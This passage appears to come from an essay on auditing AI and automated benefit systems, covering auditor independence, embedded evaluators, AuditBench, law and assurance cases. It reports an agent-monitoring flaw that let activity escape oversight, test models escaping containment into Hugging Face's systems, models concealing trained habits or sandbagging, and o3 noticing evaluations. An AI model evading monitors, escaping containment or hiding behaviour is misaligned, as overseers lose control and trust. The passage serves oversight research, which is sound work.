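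The agency later reviewed its findings from the first two years. It concluded that 85 percent of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have dealt with different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates does not show how much they helped. The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.

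The agency itself produced these figures, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. It could calculate them because each finding concerned a named person whose case someone could reopen. Fraser could not calculate an equivalent rate for Horizon. For most of the system's life, he had no figures for how many corrections the Post Office had issued because of faults, or for how many corrections subpostmasters had successfully disputed.

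## What independent audit adds, and what it can miss

The subpostmasters had to go to court to see most of Fujitsu's fault records. An audit should uncover such evidence sooner, because an auditor neither built nor runs the system and has less to lose from finding a fault. How far this holds depends on who pays the auditor and can dismiss it, where it gets its information, and whether its methods share the system's faults.

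| Examiner | Who pays and can end the work | Where the information comes from | Could its methods share the system's faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | The developer | Its own records and staff | Very likely, since the same people use the same tools |
| An evaluator the developer pays | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Yes, if it borrows the developer's tests or models |
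| A state body | The public, and the developer cannot dismiss it | Whatever the law lets it demand, though the developer wrote most of it | Yes, if it borrows them too |

A developer's own assessment still has value, because nobody else knows the system as well and outsiders can review the assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of AI models automating research. METR updated its review to anticipate changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report's public text. But someone reviewing a developer's report starts from the questions the developer chose to ask.

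Another problem is that an outside auditor may depend financially on the developer that pays it. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models from inside, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic is paying Accenture while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team that does the work may depend on the contract.

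*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent, even though it takes no payment from Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. More staff and stricter rules about friendships would help with the first two objections, but the third is the hardest to answer because a company can always ask an evaluator it invited in to leave.

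Banks and nuclear plants cannot make their government inspectors leave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that at least two government inspectors work permanently at each American nuclear plant, and that examiners are continuously present at the largest banks. Government inspectors have their own conflicts of interest, since an examiner who hopes for a job at a bank has a reason to be lenient. American law therefore makes some senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they supervised.

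The easiest of these problems to overlook is that an auditor's tools may share the faults of the developer's. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for a later assessment there, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Since language models tend to make the same mistakes, an auditor or government inspector who searches the records with Claude may miss what Anthropic missed when it searched them with Claude.

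### What each level of access can reveal

Until recently, most outside evaluators of AI could only send questions to a nearly finished model and read its answers. Evaluators can find many faults this way, but there are others that no question would reveal.

| What the auditor can examine | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the finished model | Bad answers to the questions asked | Rare behaviour, and faults outside the model |
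| Weights and internal signals | Things the model has learned but does not say | Faults in the surrounding software |
| Earlier versions and training records | Bad behaviour that training encouraged or later hid | Changes made after release |
| The live systems | Gaps in monitoring, permissions and routing | The reasons staff had for building them that way |
| Staff and internal documents | Known problems, and practices nobody wrote down | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

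In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. Part of this software watched only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing a single setting changed the label, so an agent's activity could escape monitoring entirely. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who only questioned the model could have missed the flaw, because it was in the monitoring software.

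An audit can also miss problems because it comes too late. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Bad behaviour can also grow during training and then become hidden, for example because the model has learned to describe its reasoning in harmless terms. An auditor who sees only the released version would then find no trace of it, even though the tendency might remain.

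Even investigators on the premises may depend on what the developer gives them. METR and Redwood could not question the model involved in the Hugging Face incident or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask OpenAI how it had compiled the datasets they were analysing, then request a fuller set of transcripts. Their visit grew from two days to six. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend combining live systems, documents and interviews, so that an auditor can check each against the others. Staff may tell an outsider about a problem they have not raised with their managers, but they may also move sensitive conversations to places the outsider can't see.

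Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor may learn secrets that would help a competitor, and hosting one takes up engineers' time. Records given to an auditor can also end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Developers would see such disclosure as a risk, though the subpostmasters would have welcomed it.

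### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers test auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. But four teams and one model are too few to show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference.

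Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They gave copies of an open model 14 different habits, such as flattering every user, inventing references, or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else's normally. They taught each habit either through example conversations or through invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses about its habit, and succeeded if any of them was right.

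| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote as if it were the user, also with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model had to continue, also with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditing program | 30.9% |
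| A change to the model's internal signals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools worked only through questions and answers. Five tools that read or altered the model's internal signals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it on models trained more strongly to conceal. On the hardest group, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

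This seems to contradict the 2025 result, but the successful teams in 2025 could search the training data, which the agent never saw. The agent was also a small model that made poor use of the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue without a helper, it never tried. While auditing a model that cheated on programming tests, it saw signals from one tool connected with programming contests but kept asking general questions about puzzles. More access therefore helps only an auditor who knows how to use it. "Questions and answers" also covers more than a customer can usually do, because the best tools bypass the normal chat format, which requires the developer's permission.

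Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates generous. The rates also don't measure false accusations, since every model in the collection concealed something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute that included harmless models. A human team could not reliably distinguish models that concealed their abilities from harmless ones, even when it was allowed to train the models.

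These rates give some idea of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that an auditor finds 58 percent of such faults and never accuses an innocent model. It will pass the 900 sound models and 42 faulty ones, so the chance that a model which passes has a hidden fault is

42 / (900 + 42) ≈ 4.5 percent

compared with 10 percent before the audit. An auditor who finds only 22 percent of the faults would reduce the chance to 8 percent. Either result is useful, but neither would justify the claim that a system cannot be at fault.

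### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise, announcing in October that a METR team had such access and would publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

The first report appeared on 5 November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

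METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

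The reason for the redactions is plausible, since the evidence concerned how to develop AI faster. But the public has to take METR's word for much of what it found, as Byerley took Silver's. The public is still better placed than Byerley, because METR does not build Claude and told its readers where evidence was missing. Redactions were less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been left out.

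OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work.

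Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its staff will not have employee-level access, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

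NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may prove to be a first step.

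Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But in the meantime, operators keep using the system without knowing about the fault. A delay of fixed length would limit that harm.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should stay with developers permanently, publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep control of what those reports say. A permanent team can notice changes and check that repairs work. It may also grow too friendly with the developer, so they suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere review its findings. They also mention a clause letting a company withdraw before publication, as one way to reassure developers. This idea is less convincing,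 because if companies with bad results used the clause, the public would read only the good results.

### Measuring from outside

An evaluator who uses only the access customers have doesn't need permission to publish. Suppose such an evaluator gives several AI agents the same tasks and finds that the agents' cheating rates range from 1 to 40 percent of runs.

A difference this large would help an operator choose a model, and no developer would have selected the tasks. But the rates would apply only to the evaluator's tasks and might be quite different for the operator's own work. A bank could reasonably use the ranking to decide which models to test first, then measure how often they cheat on its own tasks. Outside tests of this kind also can't show why a model cheats, which its developer would need to know to fix it.

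### What the law requires

American state laws mainly cover developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

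Publication lets outsiders compare a developer's promises with what they can see of its conduct. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year, starting in 2028, to perform "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must therefore decide whether the developer followed the law, including the framework it published. A developer with a weak framework could comply fully and still have an unsafe model, just as a program can meet a faulty specification. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

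None of these state laws would normally cover a small contractor that builds a benefits system for a public agency, but the European Union's AI Act would. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they decide who qualifies for essential public benefits or who is creditworthy. Before selling such a system, the developer must establish that it meets requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

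Developers of benefits and credit systems make this assessment themselves. The Act requires an accredited outside body to do it for some systems that identify people by their physical features, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

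A practical argument for self-assessment is that the law covers many systems, few outside bodies can examine them, and a public authority can still demand the developer's records later. But an operator in Byerley's position needs somebody else to check whether the developer's confidence in its own work is justified. An agency buying a benefits system can ask for an outside audit in the contract even though the Act doesn't require one.

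Charnock and colleagues note that developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful general-purpose models. The code allows some exceptions.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case shows the reasoning that takes an auditor from test results, proofs and interviews to an opinion. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives the evidence for each. A good one also records the doubts that remain. Engineers have written assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them too, calling them safety cases.

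Suppose an agency uses a language model to read applications for a housing benefit. The model extracts facts such as income and rent, and an ordinary program applies the rules to them. The developer claims that between January and June the system will wrongly refuse fewer than 1 in 200 eligible applicants, or 0.5 percent. If an eligible person has supplied the right documents, a wrong refusal can happen only if the model misreads them, the program misapplies the rules or the rules themselves are wrong. So

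P(wrong refusal) ≤ P(misreading) + P(misapplied rule) + P(wrong rule)

where the misreadings that count are those bad enough to cause a refusal.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely misreads documents badly enough to cause a refusal | Caseworkers read 1,600 eligible applications without seeing the model's answers, and found two such misreadings | Only 60 of the applicants were self-employed |
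| The program applies the written rules correctly | A machine-checked proof | The proof assumes that the computer hardware works |
| The written rules match the law | Two benefits lawyers compared them separately | A court is considering whether student loans count as income |
| The system will not change before July | The contract forbids updates, and staff repeat the test every month | The developer might change its servers without telling the agency |

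With two misreadings in 1,600 applications, the misreading rate is below about 0.39 percent with 95 percent confidence. That leaves 0.11 percentage points for other kinds of mistake, which may not be enough. If the court decides that student loans are not income, and the present rule wrongly excludes 2 percent of eligible applicants, the claim is false even if the model reads every document correctly. The model misread none of the self-employed applicants' documents, but 60 results show only that its misreading rate for this group is probably below 5 percent. The agency could test more of these applications, or send them all to staff in the meantime.

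An auditor can challenge each part of a case like this separately. A lawyer who knows nothing about AI can examine the rules, and a statistician can ask how the agency chose the 1,600 applications. If the auditor finds a mistake, everyone can see which parts of the argument depend on it. By contrast, Byerley could only accept or reject Silver's assurance as a whole.

The main danger is that people write an assurance case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious hazards. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. An independent adviser was involved, but that was not enough, because somebody also needed to look for reasons why the safety claim might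 be false.

### Relying on something simpler

The housing system partly follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to surround an AI model with simpler components, because a conventional program applies the rules. The agency could go further by adding a few lines of code that let the system approve applications on its own but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. An examiner who knew nothing about the model could then establish that no one will lose the benefit without a human decision.

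Reviewing every proposed refusal takes staff time. If the agency receives 200,000 applications a year and the system proposes to refuse 30 percent of them, caseworkers must review 60,000. At 20 minutes each, that is 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about 12 people. The review also guarantees only that a person will decide, and people who trust the system may simply agree with it. In Michigan, many fraud findings were wrong even though staff had taken part in them. The agency would do better to have caseworkers decide from the documents before they see the system's proposal.

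A simple component can't guard against a danger that takes judgement to recognise. Ordinary code can check that the rent on an application matches the landlord's records, but it can't tell whether a handwritten letter shows that a couple have separated. A guard against such a misreading would probably have to be another language model, which might misread the same letter. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best where designers can arrange for serious harm to occur only through a step that ordinary code can control, such as a payment or a refusal.

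### What an opinion can't cover

An audit describes a particular version of a system at a particular time. METR's assessment of the four companies covered the month to 16 March 2026, and the report came out in May. Developers may change models, tools and permissions every few weeks, so some of what an auditor examined may be gone by the time anyone reads the opinion. An operator should therefore ask which later changes would invalidate the opinion, and require the developer to report them. Continuous assessment shortens this delay, but somebody still has to decide whether each change matters.

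Auditors may also lack a test oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a given answer is correct. A skilled caseworker can usually tell whether a housing application meets the rules, but perhaps nobody can tell whether a plan for the world's steel is the best available. Without an oracle, an auditor can examine how the developer built and tested the system and look for contradictions among its answers, but cannot count the wrong ones. An honest auditor would state this limit in the audit opinion and would not present good paperwork as evidence that the system's decisions were good.

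Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, mentioned that it might be under evaluation more often as training went on, with the share of cases rising from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one stage. The model could have recognised more tests than it mentioned, and recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour. But an auditor who relies on artificial tests has to consider that good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

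As a simple precaution, the housing system's auditor can randomly select applications the system has already decided and have caseworkers decide them again. Nothing the system does during the audit can affect those earlier decisions. This works for mistakes that happen often enough to appear in a sample and do little irreversible harm before anyone finds them. It would not help with a model that behaves well for years and then does something catastrophic, because the records from before the catastrophe would show nothing wrong.
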